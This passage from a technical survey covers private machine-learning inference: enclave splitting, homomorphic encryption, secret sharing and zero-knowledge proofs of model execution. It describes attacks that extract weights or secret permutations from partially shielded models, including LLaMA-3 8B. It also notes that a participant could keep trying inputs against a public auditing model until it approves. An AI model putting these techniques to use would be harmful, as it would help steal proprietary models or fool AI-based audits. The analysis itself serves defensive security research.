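and only RT can be computed in advance. Computing QT and RK during the query takes twice as much work as computing QK directly. Freivalds' check would still detect altered results, but input privacy needs another method. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for language models, combines the split with differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn instead of hiding the data completely. Its threat model also assumes that the GPU carries out every computation as specified, an assumption that Slalom doesn't need.

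Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, partly because the weights change at every step and make the prepared values useless. Ge and colleagues address one form of this problem, in which a company must prove that it added the privacy-protecting noise it promised. Their enclave recomputes a random sample of the GPU's training steps. This added 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the running time on language-model tasks, while training entirely in the enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

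Sampling detects frequent cheating but often misses isolated cheating. If the enclave rechecked 5 per cent of the steps, one altered step would go undetected 95 per cent of the time, but 50 altered steps would all go undetected only about 8 per cent of the time. Ge and colleagues accept this risk because attacks on fewer than 50 steps gained little in their tests. A hospital could not accept it for diagnoses, since each wrong answer affects a patient. The GPUs in Ge and colleagues' system also use ordinary rounded arithmetic, so the enclave has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest trainer can hide small changes within that tolerance.

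### Why weights are harder to hide than inputs

It may seem that the enclave could blind the weights just as it blinds the input. Suppose it gives the GPU W + R, where R is random noise. The GPU returns

x(W + R) = xW + xR

and the enclave has to subtract xR. When Slalom blinds an input, the enclave can multiply the noise by the weights in advance because it already knows the weights. Here it would have to multiply the noise by an input that has not yet arrived. If R is completely random, computing xR takes as much work as computing xW, so the enclave might as well run the layer itself.

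Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, use this case to explain the alternatives designers chose. Some used disguises with enough mathematical structure to be undone with little computation, but that structure also gives an attacker a pattern to look for. Others left some layers undisguised and kept only the rest in the enclave.

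Most of these systems are meant for phones and similar devices. As with MLCapsule, the person who might steal the model is the device's owner.

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) kept a network's last layers in Arm TrustZone and ran the rest in the phone's normal operating system, without a GPU. It was mainly meant to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. For a medical model, that could reveal that someone was a patient at a certain clinic. Earlier research had found that the last layers hold the most information about which records were in the training data. On a development board comparable to a phone, hiding only the last layer reduced the attacker's success to that of guessing and added about 3 per cent to processor time. Hiding as many layers as would fit made a single inference take up to ten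 times as long, though much of that time was spent starting the enclave program. The researchers did not test whether someone could steal the weights.

SOTER (2022) hides randomly selected layers, 20 per cent of the total in the recommended setting. It multiplies the weights of each remaining linear layer by a secret number before giving them to the GPU, and the enclave divides the GPU's result by the same number.

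*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) sends every linear layer to the GPU with its weights disguised. In a convolutional layer, it replaces each filter w (a small block of weights) with λw + f, where λ is a secret number and f is a random filter. It shuffles the random filters in among the disguised ones, and the GPU applies both. The enclave keeps track of which results belong together, so it can subtract the random filter's result from the disguised filter's result and divide by λ. A layer with 64 filters grows to 76. ShadowNet also blinds the data passing between layers, with a new mask for every layer and every inference.

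On the same type of board that DarkneTZ used, ShadowNet increased inference time by 61 per cent for AlexNet and 221 per cent for ResNet-44. Loading new masks took about 200 of the 284 milliseconds that ShadowNet added to MobileNet's inference time. Using the GPU made ShadowNet only 9 to 13 per cent faster on three networks and slower on the fourth, because the board kept switching between the GPU and the enclave.

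Sun and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees a disguised layer cannot tell which of many possible originals is the true one, assuming all the candidates are equally plausible at the start. They also conjecture that stealing the model from the device takes roughly as many queries as stealing it through an ordinary online service.

### What an attacker can do with a public model

Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one on their own data. The resulting weights are often close to the public model's, which anyone can download. An attacker therefore starts with a good guess at what the enclave hides, and ShadowNet's candidates are no longer equally plausible.

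*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five partial-shielding designs against such an attacker. The attacker also had the weights that each design exposed and could query the protected model, with the number of queries kept below 1 per cent of the size of the training set. The study used all this information to build a copy of the model, measured the copy's accuracy, and also tried membership inference. For comparison, it ran both attacks with the whole model inside the enclave and with no protection.

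The table gives averages over three networks and four image datasets, relative to full shielding. TEESlice is the researchers' own proposed repair.

| Design | What the enclave hides | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| ShadowNet | non-linear layers and the keys to the disguise | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| DarkneTZ | the last layer | 3.92× | 1.28× |
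| SOTER | a random fifth of the layers | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| TEESlice | all privately trained parts | 1.23× | 1.00× |
| Full shielding | the whole model | 1.00× | 1.00× |

On average, ShadowNet was no better than leaving the weights unprotected, and the attacker could recover 95 per cent of the disguised weights. The original ResNet18 model was 95.9 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. A copy stolen under full shielding was 19.9 per cent accurate, while copies stolen from DarkneTZ, ShadowNet and SOTER reached 87.6, 91.6 and 92.6 per cent.

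Results varied considerably around the averages. On a dataset of faces, even full shielding left the attacker with a copy about 45 to 49 per cent accurate, so a copy stolen from any other design could not have been much more than twice as accurate. With AlexNet on another dataset, copies stolen from SOTER and ShadowNet were less than half as accurate as the original. These designs sometimes make theft harder, but a company could not know beforehand whether they would do so for its own model.

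How well DarkneTZ protects against membership inference also depends heavily on the attack. DarkneTZ found that hiding the last layer reduced membership inference to guessing when the attacker analysed the layers that remained visible. Zhang and colleagues used those layers to build a complete substitute model, then analysed the substitute. The hidden layer was much less of an obstacle because the attacker could train a replacement for it.

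Hiding more layers helps, but the amount needed varies from case to case. For AlexNet on two of the datasets, DarkneTZ's approach matched full shielding only when the enclave ran the entire network, but on the other two it was enough to run about 39 per cent of the computation there. Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict the amount needed without running the attacks.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to designers training the model on private data before dividing it, so that the private data influenced every layer. TEESlice divides the model first. The company takes a public model, leaves its weights unchanged and attaches small private "slices", which it trains on its own data. The GPU runs the public part, which contains nothing secret, and the enclave runs the slices. An automatic procedure removes slices for as long as the model stays accurate. Zhang and colleagues report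 no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial-shielding designs.

The TEESlice paper describes the protection as equal to full shielding, which slightly overstates how well it prevents theft of the weights. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy was 30.9 per cent accurate with TEESlice and 14.6 per cent with full shielding, though both copies would be useless. A more serious limit is TEESlice's need for a suitable public model to build on. A company that trained its whole model in secret has no public part to put on the GPU. Such a company is also less exposed to this kind of attack, since the attacker has no similar public model to start from.

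### Better disguises and the attacks on them

Other researchers kept the original order and tried to improve the disguise, as Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. In 2025, *Game of Arrows* showed that five lightweight schemes shared a weakness. Each column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Multiplying it by a secret number changes its length and shuffling changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction, so the disguised arrows still point roughly the same way as those in the public model.

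The same paper proposed ArrowCloak, which tilts every arrow by adding some multiple of one secret arrow. The paper argued that undoing this would be as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography rests. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. It needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but it showed only that ArrowCloak could be rewritten to resemble Learning with Errors.

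The scheme was also insecure in practice. Because every disguised vector contained some of the same secret vector, Liu and colleagues could identify the shared part and remove it, using only the public model and the disguised weights, without any queries. Their reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs. Using more secret vectors reduced agreement from 95.5 per cent with 64 vectors to 48.1 per cent with 512, but each extra vector adds to the enclave's computation.

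Zhou and colleagues show that ShadowNet, SOTER, ArrowCloak and several other schemes all disguise weights with combinations of four operations: shuffling, scaling, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a mask built from a few vectors. They broke the combination of all four, so rearranging the same operations will not produce a secure scheme. When they added two new operations, their attack did no better than an attacker who could only query the model. They tested the new version only against an attack designed for the old one, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also withstood the attack its developers tested it against.

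### Reused noise in language-model schemes

All these attacks rely on a public model related to the secret one. The attacks in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) need no such model, because the schemes they target reuse secret noise.

One of their targets was TransLinkGuard, which shuffles a language model's weights so that they work only with data shuffled in the matching order. The enclave stores this secret order and hides it from the GPU by adding noise to the data before shuffling, then subtracting the noise's effect from the result. As in Slalom, computing that effect means multiplying the noise by a weight matrix. For LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, this took over 70 milliseconds per layer in the enclave, or more than two seconds per token.

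The shortcut is to prepare a small set of noise vectors, say ten, together with their effects. For each query, the enclave mixes the vectors in random proportions and mixes their effects in the same proportions, which takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer. The shortcut relies on the false assumption that a random mixture of a few secret vectors hides data as well as new noise would.

For example, suppose the noise is always some multiple of (1, 2, 3). The GPU then receives (x₁ + a, x₂ + 2a, x₃ + 3a) for an unknown a. Twice the first number minus the second is 2x₁ − x₂, which contains no noise. In LLaMA-3 8B, the data at this point consist of 14,336 numbers. Ten noise vectors can hide at most ten independent combinations of them, which leaves at least 14,326 exposed to anyone who works out which combinations are free of noise.

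Saini and colleagues recovered the secret order for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about 6 minutes and one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model in about 101 minutes. With all the layers unlocked, the copy of LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34 per cent on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the enclave. Preparing more noise vectors, or mixing a different random subset each time, only delayed the attack.

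The integrity checks in SOTER and a similar system, TSQP, also failed because they reused secrets. Their enclaves check the GPU's results by mixing the real data with test inputs whose correct outputs are already known. Each test input is a combination of the same ten secret vectors. An operator who learns to recognise these combinations can process the tests correctly and alter everything else. Slalom can safely reuse its secret check vector because it never sends the vector to the GPU, whereas SOTER has to send its test inputs there.

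Saini and colleagues attacked their own reimplementations of these systems. SOTER and TSQP reuse prepared vectors by design, while for TransLinkGuard the researchers argue that any practical version would have to do the same. In their tests, computing new noise on demand was 37 to 55 times slower than reusing it. LLaMA-3 8B, for example, took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt with new noise, compared with 3.6 seconds with reused noise.

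Slalom solves this by preparing noise in advance and using it only once, but that would be hard to sustain for a language model. The enclave would need at least two seconds to prepare the noise for each token, or over half an hour for a 1,000-token answer. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could prepare single-use noise and send it to the device. The device would then need a network connection to run the model, and the company would have to operate a server that does much of the multiplication the split was meant to move to the GPU.

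## Inference on encrypted or secret-shared data

Every design described so far needs a processor that keeps its contents hidden from its owner. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation rely instead on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, or on organisations that agree not to pool their information. These methods are slow, mostly because of the non-linear steps, which took very little computation in Slalom's enclave.

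### One layer on encrypted numbers

The layer used earlier to explain blinding, 3x₁ + 5x₂, should output 47 for the record (4, 7). The company knows the weights 3 and 5, and the hospital wants to hide the record.

A toy version of the encryption works modulo 1,000, with 123 as the hospital's secret key. To encrypt a number m, the hospital picks a random a and a small error e, and sends the pair (a, 123a + 10m + e).

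1. For 4, the hospital draws a = 200 and e = 1. The second entry is 24,600 + 40 + 1 = 24,641, so it sends (200, 641).
2. For 7, it draws a = 57 and e = −1. The second entry is 7,011 + 70 − 1 = 7,080, so it sends (57, 80).
3. The company multiplies the first pair by 3 and the second by 5, and adds them. It returns (885, 323).
4. The hospital computes 323 − 123 × 885, which is 468 modulo 1,000. It rounds this to 470 and divides by ten to get 47.

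The company did the layer's arithmetic without the key. Without the errors, anyone who knew the original values of a few encrypted numbers could solve for the key. Real schemes also use a key made of thousands of numbers, and recovering it is then a version of the Learning with Errors problem.

The errors also limit how much computation is possible. The two ciphertexts had errors of size 1, and the result had an error of size 2. If that error had been above 5, the hospital would have rounded to the wrong answer. Multiplying two ciphertexts together makes the error grow much faster than multiplying a ciphertext by a known weight.

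Most encrypted language models use the CKKS scheme, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and treats the encryption's error as rounding error. Each multiplication uses up one "level". When the levels run out, the server must run a "bootstrap", a computation that restores them without decrypting anything. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) used settings that allow 13 levels between bootstraps. One bootstrap took 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

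### One layer on shares

In secure multi-party computation, the hospital can split its record between two servers. Working modulo 100, it splits 4 into 61 + 43 and 7 into 18 + 89.

- Server A receives 61 and 18. It computes 3 × 61 + 5 × 18 = 273, which is 73.
- Server B receives 43 and 89. It computes 3 × 43 + 5 × 89 = 574, which is 74.
- The hospital adds 73 and 74 and gets 147, which is 47.

Each server receives two random numbers that are equally likely whatever the record is, so no amount of computing power would let it recover the record from them. But if the two operators combine their shares, they can read the record at once.

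Both servers used the weights openly here. To hide the weights too, the company splits them into shares as well, and the servers then have to multiply two numbers that neither of them knows. The usual method uses up a random triple a, b and c, where c = ab, which the servers also hold only as shares. To multiply w = 3 by x = 4 with the triple 5, 9 and 45, they reveal w − a = −2 and x − b = −5, which say nothing about w and x because a and b are random. Then

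wx = (−2)(−5) + (−2) × 9 + (−5) × 5 + 45 = 12

and each server can compute its own share of this sum. Every multiplication of two secrets needs a new triple and an exchange of messages. Somebody also has to prepare the triples, either through more cryptography or by acting as a trusted dealer. *SHAFT*, a fast protocol for language models from 2025, depends on such a dealer, as *SecMoE* (2026) points out. The hospital would then have to trust one more organisation.

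### Why non-linear steps are expensive

CKKS and similar schemes offer addition and multiplication, so a server can compute only polynomials. No polynomial exactly computes ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) uses networks that square each number instead. Squaring turns −3 into 9, where ReLU gives 0, so the company has to train a network with squaring and may lose accuracy.

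*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) keeps ReLU, but uses a different method for it than for the linear layers. The server runs each linear layer on encrypted data, and the client and server then hold secret shares of the result. They compute ReLU on these shares with a garbled circuit. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and encrypts each gate's truth table. The other can decrypt exactly one row per gate, without learning which bit the row represents. The circuit adds the shares, checks the sign of the sum and outputs new shares of either the sum or zero. The parties then return the data to encrypted form with a fresh, small error, so Gazelle needs no bootstrapping.

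Garbled circuits are used for ReLU rather than matrix multiplication because of their size. The number of operations in a matrix multiplication grows with the square of the input, so its garbled circuit would be enormous, while the circuit for ReLU grows only in proportion to the input. Even so, 1,000 ReLUs took Gazelle 201 milliseconds and 1.68 MB of traffic, not counting preparation, compared with 1.4 milliseconds and 0.093 MB for 2,048 squarings. Per number, ReLU was nearly 300 times slower than squaring.

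Language models add softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions by computing eˣ for each score x and dividing by the total. A server working on ciphertexts has to approximate both operations. For example, (1 + x/8)⁸ takes three squarings and is close to eˣ when x is small. At x = −1 it gives 0.34 instead of 0.37, but at x = −20 it gives 25.6 instead of about two billionths. The designer therefore has to know the range of the scores in advance, and a polynomial that is accurate over a wider range uses more levels. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that bootstraps that have to run one after another in softmax and normalisation were among the main causes of delay in an encrypted Llama-3-8B.

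Multi-party protocols can compute these functions more exactly, but they require more messages. Some designers change the functions instead. According to *SharedRequest* (2026), MPCFormer trains a model to work with approximations that are easier to compute, and SecFormer redesigns softmax and normalisation. *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for models of DNA sequences, sends the data back to the client, which computes the non-linear steps exactly and returns the results. This requires the client to exchange messages with the server twice per layer.

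Generating text needs one more non-linear step, picking the highest-scoring token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025) devised a polynomial method for this in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*. It outputs an encrypted list with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Kanpak and Unat's system, AR-HE, multiplies this list by the model's entire token table to fetch the next input, much as an oblivious lookup reads every row to hide which one is needed.

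### From handwritten digits to language models

| System | Network and input | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets, 2016 | small digit classifier, one image | one PC | 297.5 s |
| Gazelle, 2018 | the same classifier, one image | two four-thread cloud machines | 0.03 s |
| Gazelle, 2018 | larger CIFAR-10 classifier, one image | two four-thread cloud machines | 12.9 s |
| TurboFHE, 2026 | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 private tokens | one H100 | 94.5 s |
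| TurboFHE, 2026 | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 private tokens | eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| AR-HE, 2026 | GPT-2 small, generating one token | one H100 | 544 s |
| CipherGenome, 2026 | DNA model, 1,024 tokens | two H100s | 6.85 s |

CryptoNets took nearly five minutes to classify a batch of digits, but it could classify about 59,000 an hour because each ciphertext holds the same pixel from thousands of images, and the server processes them all at once. A client with a single image would wait just as long as one with thousands.

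Gazelle removed that delay for small networks, partly by keeping the client involved. Its headline figures for CIFAR-10, 3.6 seconds and 0.3 GB, cover only the work done after the image arrives. With the preparation each image needs, the totals are 12.9 seconds and 1.2 GB. The client and server were in the same data centre, so a hospital with an ordinary internet connection would wait longer.

For language models, the best recent results come from running homomorphic encryption on GPUs. In 2025, THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, on one NVIDIA A100. You et al. ran THOR's published design on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds by improving the software. *Cerium* (2025) achieved the first encrypted Llama-3-8B prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt, in 43 seconds on several GPUs. Sylph later took 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, and TurboFHE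 took 21.6 seconds on the same cards without hand-tuning.

These running times are impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters, but an unprotected H100 reads 128 tokens in a small fraction of a second. A patient's file can also run to many pages, whereas 128 tokens is roughly a paragraph. With longer inputs, the encoded weights and encrypted intermediate results soon outgrow a single GPU's memory, according to *AEGIS* (2026).

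Prefill also ends before the model generates any text. AR-HE does generate text, with the client offline throughout, but it runs GPT-2 small, which has less than a fiftieth of Llama-3-8B's parameters. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds on one H100, and each further token took 544 seconds, so a 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours. Kanpak and Unat also tried having the client decrypt the scores and pick each token, but this reduced the server's time by only 2.2 per cent. For Llama-3-8B with a context of 32 tokens, they project 26 minutes of bootstrapping per generated token.

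Part of this gap is probably avoidable. AR-HE spent about 395 of its 544 seconds per token on 1,072 bootstraps, at 368 milliseconds each. TurboFHE performs a bootstrap in 18.8 milliseconds on an H100, but with different settings, so the two times are not directly comparable. Even if AR-HE's bootstraps were that fast, its other operations would still take about two and a half minutes per token.

Speed comparisons between systems need some care. *Cachemir* (2026), which introduced an encrypted store of earlier tokens' intermediate results, estimates its competitors' times from operation counts instead of running their systems. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) reports 1.61 seconds per token, against 200 seconds for PUMA, a multi-party system running LLaMA-7B. The 1.61 seconds is an average over about 1,000 tokens processed together. A model generates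 an answer one token at a time, so users would not see that speed in a conversation.

Combining the two methods still helps, as it did in Gazelle. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and multi-party computation for the rest. On BERT-Base, this took from half to less than a third of the time that homomorphic encryption alone took with the same underlying software.

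Network transfer can cancel such gains. CipherGenome takes 6.85 seconds, about five times the 1.33 seconds its model takes without protection and by far the smallest slowdown among these systems. But it exchanges 8.94 MB per token, or about 9 GB for 1,024 tokens, and was tested on a single pair of GPUs. Transferring that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second would alone take more than a minute. *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server system tested on 128-token inputs with one RTX PRO 6000 per server, includes projected times for a wide-area network. These assume 400 MB per second and a delay of 4 milliseconds, which is more realistic for two nearby data centres than for a hospital and a distant cloud.

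Training on encrypted data is at an earlier stage than inference. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B by training a small set of additional weights. Remote machines did the heavy computation, applying the public base weights to encrypted data, while the data's owner stayed online and directed the training. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs no such exchange between the owner and remote machines, but its measured example is a two-layer model with a batch of 16 inputs, which took 650 seconds.

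### Who has to behave, and who learns what

Nearly all these systems, including Gazelle, AR-HE and FuseFSS, assume "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Mosformer, a three-party system listed in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026), is a rare exception built to withstand "malicious" parties, who may also deviate from the protocol.

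The parties also learn different things:

- In Gazelle, the company learns the size of the image and nothing else about it. The client learns how many layers the network has and how large each one is, but not the weights, the filter sizes or which layers are convolutional.
- In AR-HE, the server holds the weights unencrypted. It also knows the length of the prompt and the number of tokens to generate.
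- *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) treats the architecture and weights as public, which suits an openly published model but not the company's secret one.

Homomorphic encryption of this kind therefore protects the hospital from the machine's operator but does not protect the company. On a rented machine, the cloud operator could copy the weights, as it could with Slalom. Encrypting the weights under the hospital's key would hide them from the operator, but the hospital could then decrypt them if it obtained the ciphertexts. Secret sharing protects the weights better, because the company can split them between two cloud operators that do not collude.

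Keeping the weights on the server does not by itself hide them from the hospital. In the toy example, the company returned (885, 323). The hospital knows that it drew 200 and 57, so it can work out that 200w₁ + 57w₂ equals 885 modulo 1,000. Combining this with 4w₁ + 7w₂ = 47 lets it find both weights. Gazelle's design therefore requires "function privacy", which means that the returned ciphertext reveals only the answer, even to someone with the key. A server can achieve this by adding a fresh encryption of zero with enough extra error to hide any traces of the weights.

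CKKS is also vulnerable to a known attack that recovers the secret key when the client sends decrypted results back to the server. Kanpak and Unat rule this out by assuming that the client never does so. A hospital would break that assumption if it complained about a wrong answer by sending the company the exact decrypted output.

None of this shows the hospital which model the company used. If the company had multiplied by 3 and 4 instead of 3 and 5, the hospital would still have decrypted a valid result, 40. Allen and colleagues note that it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they claim. Security against malicious parties does not solve this problem either, because a company can follow the protocol faithfully with weights that no auditor has seen. The company still has to commit to its weights and prove that it used them, for instance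 with a zero-knowledge proof.

### How firm the mathematics is

CKKS relies on Ring-LWE, a version of Learning with Errors whose algebraic structure makes computation faster. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of this problem much faster than anyone had thought possible. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical even on a large quantum computer. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

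Much of the reassurance that followed concerned encryption standards, but homomorphic encryption uses algebraic structures of much higher "degree", and the algorithm's advantage grows with the degree. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use degrees from 256 to 1,024, far below the sizes at which the attack would pay off. TurboFHE, AR-HE and Cachemir all use 65,536. This does not mean that anyone can break them, and no existing quantum computer can run such an attack. But an operator can store encrypted patient records today and try to decrypt them later, and CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon. Hospitals therefore have more reason to worry if their records must stay private for decades rather than for a year.

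The basic step of secret sharing depends on two organisations keeping their shares apart for as long as the data must stay secret, not on Ring-LWE or any other hard problem.

### Asking a trusted model instead

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) observe in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* that people need these protocols only because they lack a third party everyone trusts, and propose that a capable model could fill that role. The participants agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. Each participant submits its private data, the model produces an answer, and the environment then erases everything.

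In one of their examples, research groups want to know whether they are working on the same question without revealing their plans. Each group submits its list of projects, and the model may output only yes or no. In another, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data safely, and the business wants to keep its code secret. The model reads the code and gives a one-word answer. Here the model does the auditing, rather than being audited as in an attestable audit.

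The proposal requires a model that keeps no memory of what it processes, is good enough at the task, and is aligned with what the participants expect. It also requires an environment that controls what goes in and out, in a way the participants can verify. Restricting the output provides much of the protection, because a yes or no answer reveals at most one bit, however badly the model behaves. Repeated questions weaken this limit, since twenty answers can reveal twenty bits.

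If the participants can agree on a model and a prompt, encrypted inference can compute the model's answer to "are these two projects in competition?", because running that model on that prompt is an exact function. Shumailov and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that cryptography cannot handle such tasks because nobody can write down an exact function for that question. The task is out of reach because encrypted inference takes too much computation. That limit has moved since January 2025, when nobody had yet run Llama-3-8B under encryption even as far as the end of the prompt. An encrypted model could now read two short project descriptions in under two minutes, though it would still be slow to write more than a word in reply.

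In their own test of a model in this role, Gemini-1.5-Flash was right 35 per cent of the time when asked whether a proposed graph colouring gave any two connected nodes the same colour. The test used 1,000 random graphs with 5 to 25 nodes. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, since it specified colours 1 to 3 but gave an example containing colour 0. The model is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. Even a stronger model would not offer the same kind of assurance as a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the verifier make the chance of accepting a false claim as small as it likes. People measure a model's error rate on past examples, and it may not hold for the next input, including one that a participant has written to mislead the model.

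The more basic objection is that the proposal brings back the trust that cryptography was meant to remove. Participants have to believe that whoever runs the model cannot read their data or change the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host, an enclave or both. They concede in a footnote that this replaces one trusted party with another, but argue that the new one requires less trust because a model without memory, confined to a few outputs, can reveal little. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about the model, but an operator who breaks into the hardware that enforces the erasure and the output filter can still read the inputs directly.

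Using an enclave also creates a conflict that the paper identifies but does not resolve. The model's weights and code generally have to be public for participants to check everything the enclave runs. A dishonest participant can then download the model and privately try inputs until one produces the answer it wants. For example, a business facing the regulator's one-word test could keep rewriting the comments in its code until the model approved it.

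## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model was run or evaluated correctly

Encrypted inference hides the hospital's record but doesn't show the hospital which model answered. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the model's weights. The company publishes a commitment to its weights once, and can then prove that those weights produced any given answer or benchmark score. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, without an enclave. The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof, which fell sharply in 2026.

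### Turning a model into equations

If a ReLU follows the layer from the earlier examples, 3x₁ + 5x₂, the correct output for the record (4, 7) is 47.

The company first commits to its weights by hashing 3 and 5 together with a long random number and publishing the hash. Nobody can feasibly find other weights with the same hash, so the company cannot switch models later. Without the random number, anyone could hash pairs of small numbers until one matched. A real model has too many weights to guess, but a hash without the random number would still reveal that a company was serving an unmodified public model.

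Next, the company rewrites the model as equations modulo a prime, which cryptographers call constraints. The linear part needs three:

- a = w₁x₁
- b = w₂x₂
- z = a + b

For the ReLU, the company supplies two more numbers, u and v, with z = u − v and uv = 0. If z is 47, then u = 47 and v = 0. If z is −3, then u = 0 and v = 3. In both cases u is the ReLU's output. Both numbers must also lie between 0 and a fixed limit. Because −3 equals a large positive number modulo a prime, the company could otherwise always set u = z and skip the ReLU. Enforcing the limit requires further constraints, so non-linear steps take a lot of computation here too.

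The prime must also be large enough. Modulo 17, for example, 47 and 13 are the same number, so a company could pass one off as the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that uses a 31-bit prime because small numbers make the prover faster. Because this prime is small, Solberg had to bound every intermediate value in the model to rule out this kind of cheating.

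The company then runs the model and records every intermediate value, here 12, 35, 47, 47 and 0. It has to convince the hospital that these values satisfy all the constraints and that the weights match the commitment, without sending the values or the weights.

### SafetyNets and the sum-check

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) uses the sum-check protocol, as does Sable. The protocol lets a client verify a huge sum without adding it up. For example, the server might claim that g(x, y) = 3x + 5y + xy adds up to 17 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1.

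1. The server adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends h(x) = 7x + 5.
2. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 12 = 17. It picks a random number, say 10, and computes h(10) = 75. The server must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 75.
3. The server sends k(y) = 15y + 30. The client checks that k(0) + k(1) = 30 + 45 = 75, picks another random number, say 4, and computes k(4) = 90.
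4. The client computes g(10, 4) itself, gets 90 and accepts.

A server that claimed 18 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet at most once, so unless the client happened to pick that point, the server would have to defend another false claim in the next round. A sum over n variables has 2ⁿ terms, but the client needs only n rounds.

Each number in a matrix product is a sum of this kind. SafetyNets works backwards from the network's output, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about that layer's input, until the client can check the last claim against the record it sent. A wrong result has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

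SafetyNets added less than 5 per cent to the server's work on three- and four-layer networks for recognising digits and speech. The client did between an eightieth and an eighth of the work it would have needed to run the network itself. The overhead is this low partly because SafetyNets avoids the hardest parts of the problem. It squares numbers where most networks use ReLU, and it requires the client to have its own copy of the weights to check claims about them.

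Later systems let the company prove claims about committed weights without sending the weights. They also replace the client's random choices with hashes of the messages so far, so the proof is a single file that a regulator can check years later. This matters for an audit because an interactive proof convinces only the party that chose the random numbers.

### Proving a benchmark score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to benchmark results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Their open-source tool, ezkl, converts a model into constraints and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The company runs the model on a test set, then makes one proof per answer. Each proof contains a hash of the weights,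 so a reader can confirm that the same model answered every question.

South and colleagues tested eight kinds of model. Proofs for linear regression, a support vector machine and a random forest each took under 3 seconds. The table shows the results for the neural networks.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one inference | Time to verify | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
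| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how long a proof takes. The nanoGPT model had a quarter of the image decoder's parameters but took 20 times as long, mainly because it performs more operations and so needs more constraints. South and colleagues found that the size of the proving key, which has to fit in memory, limited them most. A language model also needs a separate proof for every token it generates, although several machines can make these proofs in parallel once the text has been generated.

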